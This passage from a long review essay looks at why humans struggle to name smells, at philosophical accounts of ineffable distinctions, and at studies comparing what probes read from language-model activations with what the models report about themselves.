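Olofsson and Pierzchajlo (2021) replied that Jahai speakers still name smells less well than Westerners name colours. The original results partly support this. The Jahai agreed more than the Americans about smells and less about colours, by a similar amount, so smells and colours were equal in Jahai partly because agreement about colours was weaker. The direct comparison of smells still holds, since the Jahai did better with unfamiliar materials, but the study provides no evidence that smells can be as easy to name as colours are for an English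 speaker.

Agreement also isn't the same as accuracy. People who choose from a small set of words will agree fairly often by chance. If they picked at random among 12 equally common terms, D would average 1/12, or about 0.08, compared with 0.02 for 50 terms. The Americans had hundreds of possible sources to choose from. More importantly, the two groups were doing different things. A Jahai speaker who uses the verb for stinging smells is describing a quality, much like someone who calls a chip "red", and can be right without knowing that the card smells of petrol. An American who says "petrol" is making a claim about the source. The experiment shows that people can readily describe the quality of a smell when their language has words for such qualities. It doesn't show whether the Jahai are any better at knowing what they are smelling.

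Olofsson and Pierzchajlo also called the naming of smells "uniquely poor", citing a larger study by Majid and others in which speakers of 20 languages named colours, shapes, sounds, textures, tastes and smells. On average across the languages, agreement was lowest for smells. Majid (2021), in *Olfactory language requires an integrative and interdisciplinary approach*, answered that agreement varied widely between languages. Speakers of Umpila, in Australia, agreed most about smells, and speakers of Tzeltal, in Mexico, agreed most about tastes. The Semaq Beri, another group from the Malay Peninsula, also named smells as consistently as things they saw.

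Those figures give both sides some support. Several counterexamples show that smells need not be the hardest things to name, but they are still usually hard to name. Majid accepts this. In *Limitations in odour simulation may originate from differential sensory embodiment*, Arshamian, Manko and Majid write that people around the world find it relatively hard to communicate about smells. They think this is partly because mental representations of smells are of a different kind and don't break down easily into basic elements.

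English speakers have trouble naming the source of a smell, even though they can easily name the same object when they see it. A shortage of words for smell qualities cannot explain this. Learning a dozen abstract smell words would probably help English speakers agree more and give shorter descriptions, but they still wouldn't know from the smell that a bottle contains turpentine.

### People get little practice

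Parents spend hours naming the pictures in books for their children, but hardly anyone teaches a child to name smells such as cloves. Keller suggests that most people therefore grow up with far fewer links between smells and names than between sights and names. *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting*, a review of how the senses shape early development, reports that children can name only 15% of hazardous smells but identify 79%. The review interprets this gap as a sign that the language lacks smell words, but the gap fits a lack of practice at least as well, because English has names for common hazards and adults know them.

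Huisman and Majid looked for an effect of practice by comparing smells with common and rare names. They gave Dutch speakers 24 smells, half with names that are common in Dutch, such as coffee and fish, and half with rarer names, such as anise and turpentine. On the first try, people correctly named 25.2% of the smells with common names and 17.0% of those with rare ones. Unfamiliarity with the smells doesn't explain the difference, because participants rated the smells with rare names as more familiar and said they came across them more often. They were also more likely to give a near miss, such as "fennel" for anise, when a smell had a rare name.

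The effect is modest, and it faded when the researchers counted every answer instead of just the first. People also learn common words earlier in life, so age of learning could explain the effect as well as frequency of use does. Common names help with pictures too, so word frequency can't account for the large difference between smells and pictures. The result does show that part of the difficulty in naming a smell comes from the word itself.

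Royet, Plailly and colleagues (2013), in *The impact of expertise in olfaction*, report that untrained people could identify between about 6 and 22 smells when first tested, depending on the study, and that practice improved their scores every time, whether they had to keep the labels they first made up or could change them. People who learned labels for particular smells were also better at telling those smells apart a day later.

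Majid cites evidence that consistent labels help people learn new categories of smell. In one experiment, participants spent four days learning to sort smells that came with invented words. Those who got more consistent pairings of words and smells sorted more accurately, although everyone had sniffed the same things. Everyday life seldom provides consistent labels, or any correction. A person may smell coffee every morning for thirty years without once having to name it by smell alone and find out whether she was right. Keller objects that people struggle even with smells like petrol and garlic, whose names they have had many chances to learn. But people can smell something often without practising its name, which weakens the objection.

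People can also forget new names for smells quickly. In an experiment by Dempsey and Stevenson (2002), men and women learned invented names for smells at the same rate and did equally well that day, but a week later the women remembered significantly more of them. In *What Makes a Better Smeller?* (2017), Majid, Speed and colleagues attribute the difference to memory, not to the sense of smell.

Wine tasters and perfumers have had more practice with smells than anyone, and their skill seems to lie largely in describing them. Royet and colleagues found no evidence that wine experts can detect fainter smells than other people, but the experts describe wines better. Some researchers think that experts and novices perceive a wine in much the same way but describe it differently. People learn to perceive differences between wines quickly and without instruction, but learning to describe them takes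 many years.

Expertise has limits too. Untrained people can pick out only three or four ingredients in a mixture of smells. In an experiment that Royet and colleagues describe, eight professional perfumers and flavourists could pick out no more than that, though they made fewer mistakes with mixtures of two or three. Expert descriptions can also depend on things other than smell, such as colour. Keller recounts an experiment in Bordeaux in which winemaking students described a red wine, a white wine and the same white wine coloured with an odourless red dye. Their descriptions of the dyed wine were closer to those of the red than to those of the undyed white. Keller thinks the students could probably have told the dyed wine from the real red by smell alone, but nobody tested this. If they could, they described the dyed wine wrongly even though they could smell the difference and had been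 trained in the words for it.

Practice is the best-supported way to get better at naming smells. It works best for the smells a person has practised, and nobody has shown that it would make smells in general as easy to name as pictures.

### Smell did its job without names

Møller and Köster think researchers are wrong to treat poor naming as a defect. They point out that few people can stand on their toes like a ballet dancer, and that studying how dancers do it won't reveal what feet are for. They take three uses of smell from Stevenson (guiding eating, warning of hazards and helping with social life) and add a fourth, the feeling of being safe or at home. Most of these don't require a person to identify the smell, let alone name it, just as someone can avoid rotten meat without knowing what the smell is.

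Smeets and Dijksterhuis (2014), in *Smelly primes*, suggest that evolution may have favoured moving quickly towards or away from a smell over naming it. People do judge smells mainly by pleasantness, and untrained people find it very hard to ignore even when asked to sort smells on some other basis. Kehl and colleagues found that smell-sensitive neurons in the amygdala fired more for smells the patient liked than for ones the patient disliked. Keller describes an experiment in which people either smelled something, such as fresh coffee, or looked at a matching scene, then wrote down whatever came to mind. Those who smelled something wrote less but used more emotional words.

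Researchers disagree on whether the brain registers a smell's pleasantness before or after identifying it. Majid argues that pleasantness comes first, while Olofsson and Pierzchajlo argue that identification does. Majid concedes that existing experiments differ in too many ways to settle the question. If identification came first, it would be harder to argue that smell can function without identification.

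More importantly, a lack of need doesn't explain how naming fails. People name many things that never mattered for survival, including makes of car. Names for smells are also useful in some places. The Jahai need to tell one another which animals carry the smell that attracts tigers, and they won't eat cooked food if it smells musty. Majid observes that every language with basic smell terms makes more distinctions among unpleasant smells than among pleasant ones, which is what we'd expect if people find it useful to talk about danger and decay. Psychologists mostly test naming with food and flowers, which may be the smells people have least reason to discuss.

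That suggests a testable version of the explanation, in which people name smells well when somebody depends on hearing the name. If it is right, gas engineers, cheese inspectors and foragers should be better at naming smells, but only the ones that matter to their work. They also get more practice, so an experiment would have to give two groups equal training and make the names useful to only one.

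### Which explanations can be true together

After Majid criticized *The muted sense* in 2015, Olofsson and Gottfried titled their response to call the two approaches complementary (it is listed in the University of Cambridge's *Olfaction Back in Action*), and for the most part they are. Coarse information would be one cause of failed identification, so the first two explanations may describe the same failure at different levels. Few words and little practice reinforce each other, since people who seldom talk about smells give children few chances to learn how, and Majid treats the two as a single linguistic explanation. All of this could stem from a lack of need to name smells, which would have created little selection pressure for a better route from smell to language and would give speakers little reason to coin words or teach them.

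These explanations conflict only in their stronger versions. If the wiring of the brain made good agreement about smells impossible, the Jahai could not have agreed as well as they did. If vocabulary were the full explanation, English speakers would be able to name a lemon by smell alone, since they have the word. Jönsson and Olsson's account and Keller's can both be right, but only about different failed answers, because in each case the person either had identified the smell or hadn't. The same person may recognize an onion without finding the word and a minute later fail to recognize soap.

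| Explanation | What it predicts | What would narrow the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse information reaches the language areas | People get the category but confuse similar sources, even with a list | Information from another sense, or a choice between very different answers |
| People do not identify the source | Those who cannot name a smell also cannot show in other ways that they know what it is | A familiar setting or a sight of the source |
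| The language has too few words | Speakers of languages with smell terms agree more about qualities, but not necessarily about sources | A shared set of abstract smell words |
| People get little practice | Scores rise for practised smells much more than for others | Repeated naming with consistent labels and correction |
| Smell did its job without names | People name smells best where others depend on the answer | Tasks in which a decision depends on the name |

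## What it means for a distinction to be inexpressible

A hint or a list usually helps people name a familiar smell. But sometimes a speaker can't describe a difference even with all the help she could want. This can happen for several reasons, and what helps with one may not help with another.

A speaker may be unable to express a distinction because her language lacks the word for it. Levinson and Majid, in *Differential Ineffability and the Senses*, use *ineffability* for the difficulty or impossibility of putting an experience into words. They call it weak when it holds only for a particular language at a particular time. Pirahã, an Amazonian language, has no words for numbers or colours, so nobody can say "seven red tins" in it. Strong ineffability would hold in every language, and some philosophers doubt that it exists. John Searle argued that people can in principle say anything they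 can think, because they can always add to the language.

A speaker may also have plenty of words but no way to give an adequate description of reasonable length. Most people have trouble describing a face well enough for a friend to recognize a stranger. Faces differ largely in the exact placement of their features, and proportions are hard to put into words. Levinson and Majid don't expect any language to have a word for a mouth that is wider than the distance between the pupils. A page of measurements might identify the face, but few people could produce one or use it.

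Some differences are too fine to remember. Two paint chips may look different side by side, yet someone who sees one alone a moment later can't say which it is. Naming the shades wouldn't help her, because she couldn't apply the names consistently. The philosopher Diana Raffman based an argument on such cases, and Thomas Metzinger named them "Raffman qualia", as Roden notes.

A speaker may also have no access to the state she is supposed to describe. Adults can tell male faces from female ones in about 600 milliseconds, with roughly 96% accuracy. They have words for the result, but they can't explain how they reached it because they can't observe the process. Levinson and Majid report that neither single features, such as the width of the mouth, nor the angles between features are enough to match human performance.

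Finally, the listener may lack the experience. Metzinger and Walde discuss the philosopher Jakab's claim that understanding a description of an experience never gives that experience to someone who hasn't had it. A person blind from birth won't come to see red by hearing about it, but she can learn which things are red and what people do at red lights. Descriptions of pain can also inform someone who doesn't feel it. Trott's *Language models and the ineffable* describes a medical questionnaire that asks patients to choose among words for the quality of their pain. "Throbbing", "pulsing" and "beating" all indicate a rhythm, which may help a doctor find the cause.

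Forgetting is probably the least important of these obstacles for a language model, since attention lets it draw on what it computed at earlier positions in the text. The other four can affect its reports. For instance, the human reader may lack a concept that the model uses, much as the blind listener lacks the experience of red.

### Measuring how well words work

Researchers use *codability* to mean how readily and consistently speakers can name something, but they have measured it in different ways. Levinson and Majid begin with a strict test: a language codes something if it has an expression that is true exactly when the thing is present. The English word "blue" passes. Speakers of Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea, have no word for blue, but they could say that something looks like the shallow sea over sand. This comparison conveys something about blue but doesn't code it,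 because the listener might wonder how shallow the sea is, or whether the speaker means the colour or the texture.

Brown and Lenneberg (1954) instead measured efficiency by counting the syllables and words in people's answers, timing the answers, and checking whether speakers agreed with one another and with their own earlier answers. Agreement between speakers mattered most. Simpson's index also measures this agreement, and English speakers in the Jahai study scored about 0.6 for colours and 0.1 for smells, according to Trott, in *Effing the ineffable [research review]*.

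But ten people who call every shade from turquoise to navy "blue" agree perfectly and tell a listener very little. Lantz and Stefflre (1964) instead had one person describe a colour and another use the description to pick it out of an array. On this measure, *communication accuracy*, a long or odd description scores well if the listener picks the right colour. It is the most useful of the three measures for judging a model's verbal reports, because a supervisor needs to be able to use what the model writes to tell its states apart, whether or not the model has a single word for each.

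When communication fails, either the speaker can't access the information or language can't express it. Levinson and Majid show how to separate these possibilities for faces. If the brain's system for recognizing faces passes on only a person's identity, even skilled artists should be as bad at drawing a face from memory as they are at describing it. If the problem is language, they should be able to draw what they can't describe.

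### More shades than concepts

In philosophy, the best-known argument about distinctions that outrun words concerns colour. Gareth Evans doubted in 1982 that people have as many colour concepts as there are shades they can tell apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* gives the example of two very similar reds, red27 and red29. Evans's argument from *fineness of grain* then runs as follows:

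1. A person can see that red27 and red29 are different.
2. Her experiences of the two shades therefore differ in content, meaning in how they present the world to her.
3. If her concepts captured all of that content, she would need a different concept for each shade.
4. She has only one concept, "red", for both.
5. So her experience has some content that her concepts don't capture.

Mandik (2011), in *Color-consciousness conceptualism*, rejects defending the fourth premise by counting words, because people can combine concepts without obvious limit. He cites an estimate of about ten million distinguishable colours (other estimates are nearer one or two million), against eleven basic colour words in English. But someone who doesn't know the word "vermilion" can think of the shade as redder than orange and more orange than blood, and someone who sees two reds together can think of one as the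 darker.

John McDowell attacks the same premise in another way. A person looking at a color sample can think of its color as "that shade". *Kelly and McDowell on Perceptual Content* quotes McDowell as saying that this concept is "exactly as fine-grained as the experience". With such *demonstrative concepts*, which pick something out by pointing to it, she has a concept for every shade she sees. McDowell wants this result because he thinks an experience can justify a belief only if concepts make up the experience's content.

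Even if he is right about thought, the phrase "that shade" communicates little without a sample, because it doesn't describe the color. It works in a paint shop, where the customer and the assistant can both see the chip, but not over the telephone.

The reply from memory relies on McDowell's own condition that a demonstrative concept must outlast the sample, if only briefly, to count as a concept at all. Kelly (2001), in *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience*, imagines someone who can always tell two similar greens apart side by side. She then sees one of them ten times and has to say each time whether it is the one that was on her left. She answers yes five times and no five times. Kelly concludes that she saw the difference but had no concept of either shade. He thinks this is common, since anyone who drops two paint chips may be unable to tell which one she had preferred.

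One of the two main ways to resist is Chuard's objection that people can have a concept without being able to re-identify what they saw. A woman who has lost all memory of her own life can still recognize a triangle, although she can't say whether it is the shape she saw a minute ago. This is a good objection to a general rule about concepts, but it helps McDowell less, because the woman can rely on a general concept of triangles, while someone who thinks "that shade" has only the sample.

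Mandik instead questions Raffman's account of the experience. She assumes that two blues that look different together also look different when people see them one after the other. Mandik suggests that each may look just light blue on its own, and that the difference appears only when they are together. This is possible because a colour's surroundings do change how it looks. Mandik admits that an experiment designed to rule out the effect of surroundings would challenge this simple version of his reply.

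Richard Heck's rejoinder from misperception does not depend on memory. Suppose someone has an illusion of a shade that exists nowhere in nature and that she has never seen. There is no sample for "that shade" to refer to, yet her experience has a particular content. *Conceptualism Can't Account for the Phenomenology of Hallucination* makes a related argument against McDowell's side. Defenders of McDowell's side have replied to Heck, and the dispute remains open, but Heck's argument suggests a limit on explaining a state by pointing to examples. A model that has misread a sentence may be in a state that fits nothing in the text, so pointing to the text would not show a reader what the state represents.

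Heck also argues that a person has to see a colour before she can think "that colour", so the thought can't give the experience its content. Bill Brewer, who shares McDowell's view, replies that having the experience and having the thought are the same thing. The memory cases have the same consequence for words whichever of them is right. If a person can tell two shades apart only while both samples are in front of her, names for the shades won't let her report on either one alone, though she can still say that the one on the left is darker.

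### How much information words can carry

Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States*, treat ineffability as a quantity. They work with bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The richness of a state X is its entropy H(X), the average number of bits needed to specify which state it is. If a speaker turns X into a message Y, the ineffability of X is the information the message fails to convey:

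H(X|Y) = H(X) − I(X;Y)

Here I(X;Y) is the information that the state and the message share. Suppose a bottle holds one of eight equally likely smells, four of them spices. Specifying the smell takes 3 bits. A speaker who says only whether it is a spice conveys 1 bit and leaves 2 unexpressed. Ineffability is then a matter of degree, and not mysterious. Ji and colleagues add that a picture that takes a thousand words to describe isn't necessarily ineffable, because people can say a thousand words.

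They trace the losses through several stages in the brain. They propose that activity in working memory tends to settle into one of a limited number of stable patterns, called attractors. Many starting points lead to the same pattern, so the final pattern doesn't reveal where the activity began. Putting that pattern into words loses more. Someone who says she "saw a fat cat" leaves out its colour, its pose and the room it was in. A later stage can't recover what an earlier one has lost, so the words are missing at least as much of the experience as the settled pattern is.

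The general point about information doesn't depend on the proposal about attractors, which is a theory of human consciousness. A text of n characters, each from a set of 256, holds at most 8n bits, while the state of a brain depends on up to 100 billion neurons. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) compares the tens of megabits a second that pass through the optic nerve with the few hundred bits a second, at most, that are available for conscious report.

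The same calculation is easy to do for a language model. Take a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and activations made up of 8,192 numbers, each stored in 16 bits:

log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits in one token, at most

8,192 × 16 = 131,072 bits to store one activation

131,072 ÷ 16.6 ≈ 7,900 tokens

Writing out one activation at one layer and one position would therefore take about 7,900 tokens, or roughly 6,000 English words. Readable prose would need to be longer because much of it is predictable. If each token were as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely ones, it would carry 3.3 bits, and the message would take about 39,500 tokens.

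But these figures measure storage, and an activation contains much less usable information than its storage could hold. Later layers are unlikely to depend on every digit. If only 4 of the 16 bits in each number mattered, 2,000 tokens would be enough. The numbers also tend to vary together, so some of them help to predict others. Ji and colleagues prove a result that sets a firmer limit, which is that anything computed from an input without added randomness has no more entropy than the input. A model computes its activations from the text so far, so after 100 tokens an activation can carry at most about 1,660 bits.

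Those 100 tokens are even a complete message about the activation, since anyone who has the model can feed them in and reproduce it. But the message is useless as an explanation, because it doesn't show which features of the text the model has picked up or what it will do with them.

Losing detail is often harmless, too. "A fat cat" is a good answer to someone who wants to know what scared the birds. Any single two-way distinction takes at most one bit, so even a one-token answer can convey it, but a short report can't convey all the distinctions at once. Twenty independent two-way distinctions give over a million combinations, more than ten times the number of tokens in the vocabulary, although a string of twenty letters could cover them. The loss matters when the report leaves out a distinction that changes what the model does and that the reader needs to know about, and we can't tell whether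 that has happened by counting bits.

### Can a model always answer "A" or "B"?

Given this arithmetic, one could object that any distinction a model acts on through text must be expressible. Suppose a model begins a letter with "Dear Sir" in one internal state and "Hi" in another. Some process in the model turns the difference between the states into different words, and that process could just as well produce "A" and "B".

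The objection is correct that suitable labels could exist, but it doesn't show that the model can produce them when asked. The process that selects a greeting may not be connected to the one that answers questions about the model's state. Training might connect them, as practice might for the woman with the two solvents, but the model still couldn't express the distinction before that training.

"Dear Sir" works as a label only for a reader who knows which state goes with which greeting. Ji and colleagues describe a similar case, in which Bob thinks of Beethoven almost every time Alice talks about tennis. Bob's thoughts carry a lot of statistical information about Alice's, though they have nothing to do with tennis. For communication between people, Ji and colleagues therefore prefer a different measure, the length of the shortest computer program that could rebuild the speaker's state from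 what the listener has. The more alike the two minds are, the shorter that program can be, because the listener already has much of what the words leave out.

A distinction can also affect text too weakly for any single answer to reveal it. Suppose a model opens a letter with "Hi" 55% of the time in one state and 45% of the time in the other, and the two states are equally common. The greeting then carries less than a hundredth of a bit of information about the state. A reader with one letter could do little better than guess, though someone who compared thousands of letters could detect the difference.

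Even a perfectly reliable label conveys only which of the two states the model is in. That can be valuable, because a supervisor could count how often "A" appears and might discover that false answers tend to follow it. But on first seeing an "A", she wouldn't know what the two states have in common, how they differ, whether a third state is more like one or the other, or whether she should worry. Ji and colleagues make this point about the numbers that stand for words inside a language model. Each word has an arbitrary number and a long list of values that reflects its meaning, and the number contains no information about the list.

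The sound of the word "clove" is as arbitrary as "A", but it conveys more because the listener has come across cloves and knows that they are brown, are used in cooking and smell a little like a dentist's surgery. Levinson and Majid note that a community can share a word only if its members have direct or indirect access to what it stands for. Researchers can provide that access by collecting passages that put a model into state A, and they can teach a model new words for its states. With such examples and regular use, "A" can become as informative as an ordinary word.

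So the objection refutes the claim that no possible label could mark a distinction that clearly affects a model's text. It leaves open the more modest claim that this model, with its present vocabulary and access, can't describe the state well enough for a reader who hasn't seen any examples to recognize it.

### Testing for what words cannot convey

Trott points out that a researcher testing a text-only model for some ability has to write the task and read the answer in words. If something truly can't be put into words, she can't write a test for it. If she can write one, a model could in principle have learned the right answers from text alone, perhaps with something like a giant lookup table, without having what the test was meant to detect. Trott concludes that claims about the truly ineffable are practically impossible to assess in such a model.

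This applies to tests made only of language, and Trott allows that studying a model's mechanisms might help distinguish one way of solving a task from another. A researcher testing a distinction between two of a model's own states has another advantage, because she can pick out the states without describing them, by saving the activations and collecting passages that produce each state.

A researcher could use Lantz and Stefflre's design to test whether a distinction between two internal states is inexpressible. The model describes its current state, and a reader who has seen sample passages for both states decides which one the description fits. If the model's behaviour depends on the difference, but readers do no better than chance even with long descriptions and a variety of questions, the distinction is probably inexpressible under those conditions. The researcher would also have to show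 that the model wasn't withholding the answer, and she could never rule out that an untried question would have worked.

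## Comparing what probes find with what models say

Several research teams have trained a probe to read some property from a model's activations and then asked the model about the same property. The probe often does better. It is tempting to conclude that the model knows something it can't put into words, but a study has to pass five tests before it supports that conclusion:

1. The distinction is decodable, so a probe can read it from the activations on new examples.
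2. The model uses it, so changing that part of the activations changes what the model does.
3. The model fails to report it even under the best available questioning, with several wordings, worked examples and room to reason.
4. The model isn't withholding it. Taking away the reasons to hide the answer doesn't bring the answer out.
5. The two tasks match. The probe and the model get the same items, the same options and the same amount of practice with the labels.

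A study that skips one of these steps can't rule out a less interesting explanation. For instance, if nobody has checked that the model uses the distinction, the probe may have found something that has no effect on what the model does. Mismatched tasks can also produce much of the gap between what probes find and what models say, as they did with smells.

### Sorting requests by the help they need

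AI assistants often rely on outside tools, such as a search engine or a calendar. In *Structured but Silent*, published in October 2026, researchers tested whether a model's activations show what kind of help a request needs before the model starts to answer. They sorted requests by three questions:

- Source: does the assistant need information from outside, or does it already have everything?
- Transformation: does it have to work something out, such as a sum or a comparison, or only look something up?
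- World effect: would carrying out the request change anything, as booking a flight does?

An assistant needs all three of these to find this month's utility bills and pay the largest one first, but none of them to say which chemical element has the symbol Fe.

The researchers trained three probes, one per question, on 1,600 labelled requests. Each probe read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, at the last position of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They used 160 other requests to choose the best layer for each question and tested the probes on 920 more. They then gave the model itself one request at a time, along with the definitions and four worked examples, and told it to reply with only three labels.

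| | Probe correct | Model's answer correct | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 97.3% | 78.8% | 18.5 |
| Transformation | 97.3% | 88.8% | 8.5 |
| World effect | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.2 |
| All three | 94.0% | 68.0% | 26.0 |

On 29.6% of the requests, the probes got all three labels right and the model's answer didn't. The reverse happened on 3.6%. Both were right on about 64%, and neither was on about 2%. The gap between 29.6% and 3.6% adds almost no evidence of silent knowledge beyond the overall accuracies of the probes and the model. The probes made a mistake on only 6% of the requests, so the reverse pattern could not have exceeded 6%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the model's, it would have been 4.1%, close to the observed 3.6%.

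The gap also varies widely between the three questions. It nearly disappears for world effect, where the prompt states a simple rule, which is to go by the verb. "Find a hotel" therefore counts as changing nothing, even if the person plainly wants to book one. The rule for source is harder to apply. A request to play a named song needs no outside information, but a request to book an afternoon flight to London does, because the assistant has to search for flights that fit. To show where the researchers draw the line, the model had a definition and four worked examples, three of which needed outside information, while the probe had 1,600 cases.

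The researchers also trained three classifiers on the text of the same 1,600 requests, without using Llama. The simplest only counts words and pairs of words. These classifiers got all three labels right 83% to 86% of the time, compared with 68% for the model. Since they had no access to Llama's activations, most of the 26-point gap between the probes and the model probably comes from the probes' training on the labels. The activations account for the remaining 8 to 11 points, the margin by which the probes beat the text classifiers.

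The probes' lead over the text classifiers seems to be real. On 220 misleadingly worded requests, such as a question about a figure printed in a report titled "Current Stock", the probes got all three labels right 60% of the time, compared with 36% to 39% for the text classifiers. The model's own answers to these requests would be the most informative comparison, but the researchers give its answers only for the main test.

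Another difficulty is that the question in the prompt was about the request, not the model's own state, so a wrong label may be an ordinary classification error. It counts as a failed report only if the model had already classified the request correctly in its internal processing, and nobody tested whether it had.

A fair comparison would give the probes and the model the same number of examples. Researchers could train the probes on four examples, or train the model to write the labels using all 1,600, though that might create an ability to report that the model lacked. They could also record the probability the model gives to each label and use the 1,600 examples only to choose the cut-off. This would correct for a bias toward answering "external" without teaching the model much that is new. The researchers should also let the model reason and try other wordings. They acknowledge that their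 result doesn't rule out that the models could express the labels under other prompts or after other training.

### Recognizing an answer without producing it

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, matched the tasks much more closely. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. For each question they collected 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it never came up. Several methods then scored every answer on the list, and the researchers measured how much each method "knew" as

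K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer

One method used the probability that the model would write the answer. A second showed the model the answer, asked whether it was correct and used the probability of the reply "True". The third used a probe on the model's activations. All three methods ranked the same list of answers, so the list's length couldn't favour any of them. A general tendency to say "True" wouldn't matter either, because only the order of the answers counts.

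The probe had a higher K than every method based on the model's outputs in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best output-based method, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The best output-based method was always asking the model to check an answer.

One question was which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. When it checked the answers one at a time, it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same confidence. The probe ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones. A random ordering would do that one time in 15, so this example is only weak evidence for the finding on its own.

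On 7.2% of the questions, the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave it a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked it first. Some of these cases could be luck, since a random ordering of one correct and nine wrong answers puts the correct one first 10% of the time. But 1,000 attempts at naming an author or a spouse probably produce many more than nine wrong answers, which would make a lucky ranking less likely.

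Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of the tongue. It also resembles the case of the woman who can't name cloves until she sees the word on a list. The model can write "Volvo Buses", and when asked to check that answer, it shows some of the knowledge it fails to produce unaided. So these facts are hard for the model to retrieve, but it can express them. The probe's remaining advantage is harder to interpret, because the probe was trained on answers labelled correct or incorrect, while the model had no such training for its "True" replies.

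A lack of vocabulary can't explain one failure found in models that take in pictures. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied models that join a language model to a vision encoder, which turns a picture into activations. One of their six tasks was to say which of four labelled points corresponds to a reference point, so the answer was a single letter. The models often did no better than guessing, although the encoder's activations contained the information needed to answer.

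Fu and colleagues found that probes at every layer of the language model did about as well as probes on the encoder, which suggests that the visual information does not fade on its way through. Tuning the prompt helped only somewhat. They concluded that the bottleneck is the language model's ability to interpret the visual activations. The models' answers also resembled the ones they gave without a picture, so they may have been based on the wording of the question.

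Later work supports this in part. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu et al. (2026) masked images to direct each model's attention to the regions its deeper layers had already identified as evidence. This raised accuracy in four model families without further training, so the models already had the information and could use it. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) compares models' answers with probes at the vision encoder, at its link to the language model and at the language model's output, and reports shortcomings in basic visual abilities. But the language model isn't always the weak part. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) reports that when some attention was blocked to weaken the visual activations in three models, the language model largely made up for the loss.

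### Decodable properties the model may not use

Each activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, so a simple probe has 4,096 weights to adjust. With only 1,600 training examples, some choice of weights will almost always fit the labels, even if the labels are random. Fitting the training examples is therefore not evidence that the activations encode the labels, so researchers test probes on new examples. Even then, a probe may succeed by learning which words tend to go with which label.

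In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed *control tasks* to check whether a probe is reading information the model has encoded or learning the task itself. The researcher gives every word an arbitrary label, the same one each time the word appears, and trains a probe to predict the labels. The model can't have encoded these labels, because the researcher made them up, so a probe that predicts them must have memorized which label goes with each word. If the probe does as well on these labels as on the real ones, its success on the real ones is little evidence that the model encodes them.

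Researchers now use other checks too. *Structured but Silent* uses three: the text classifiers, the misleading requests, and 400 test requests from five subject areas that the researchers kept out of that part of the training data. Such checks make it more likely that the property is in the activations, but they can't establish that the model uses it. For example, while a model does a sum, its activations may show whether the question had British or American spelling. A probe could detect this even though the answer would be the same with either spelling.

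To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change that property and observe the effect. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, did this with probes for four emotional or mental states, such as happy versus sad. They added the direction a probe had learned to the model's activations at five neighbouring layers in one run and subtracted it in another, keeping the text of the conversation the same. If the model's output shifts towards "happy" in one case and "sad" in the other, the direction affects what the model writes.

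A large push in any direction can disturb a model, so they repeated the test in two small Llama models with pushes of the same size in 20 random directions. Only four of the eight probe directions affected the model's answers more than all 20 random ones did. For the other four, the effect may have come partly from the disturbance that any push of that size can cause. Many studies that steer models would be more convincing with this control.

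Interventions have their own weakness, because they can put a model into a state it would never reach by itself. They show that the model can respond to a direction, but perhaps not that it normally does. A useful second test is to remove the property and check what the model can no longer do. Concept injection also pushes the model along a direction, but the researcher then asks the model whether it detects the change.

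*Structured but Silent* includes no intervention and states that it did not test whether models use the information when choosing a tool. The study passes the first of the five tests but does not settle the second.

### Asking a model how happy it is

Martorell and Bianchi also compared their probes with what models said about themselves. Eight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families each held 100 conversations of ten turns with a simulated user. The four probes measured how happy, interested, focused and impulsive the model was. To make the happiness probe, the researchers told the model to act happy or sad while it answered neutral questions, then compared the average activations for the two instructions. They take no position on whether models feel anything.

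The researchers first checked that the probes measured something relevant. They steered the two responses in each pair in opposite directions, then had a separate model pick, for instance, the happier one. It was right 63% to 97% of the time, depending on the model and the state.

After every turn, the researchers asked the model to rate the same state from 0 to 9. They kept each question and rating out of the conversation that followed, so earlier ratings couldn't influence later ones. They read the probe twice, once over the response before the question and once as the model began its rating.

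Over the ten turns, self-ratings of happiness, interest and focus went up while the probe scores for the same states went down. The ratings were only weakly related to probe scores taken before the rating question. Where the relationship was clearly positive, those scores explained about 2% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 13.6% for scores taken after the question. Earlier studies took probe scores only after the question, which makes self-ratings look more accurate than they are.

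Asking a model about its feelings changes the probe scores. Martorell and Bianchi compared the activations just after the question with those at the same point when the conversation continued without it. The probe scores differed by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous response shifted them just as much.

The second result suggests a less dramatic reading. Both questions require the model to answer with a single digit, and preparing to write a digit may shift the activations a long way in many directions at once. The probe may therefore be detecting the answer's format more than a change in mood. Under either reading, the rating is weak evidence about the model's state before the question. The model could still use attention to draw on its earlier activations, but the researchers found no strong evidence that it does.

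The ratings depend to some extent on the probed states. Steering moved the ratings in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state, by about one to two points on average. But the ratings also depend on states they aren't meant to measure. A rating was most strongly related to its own probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations, compared with the 8 expected from picking one of the four probes at random. In Llama 3.1 8B, the happiness rating was closely related to the probe for interest (0.77) but hardly at all to the probe for happiness (0.10). Models' ratings of their own state were also nearly as closely related to their ratings of the user as to their ratings of "the assistant". Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, were no better at matching a rating to its own probe.

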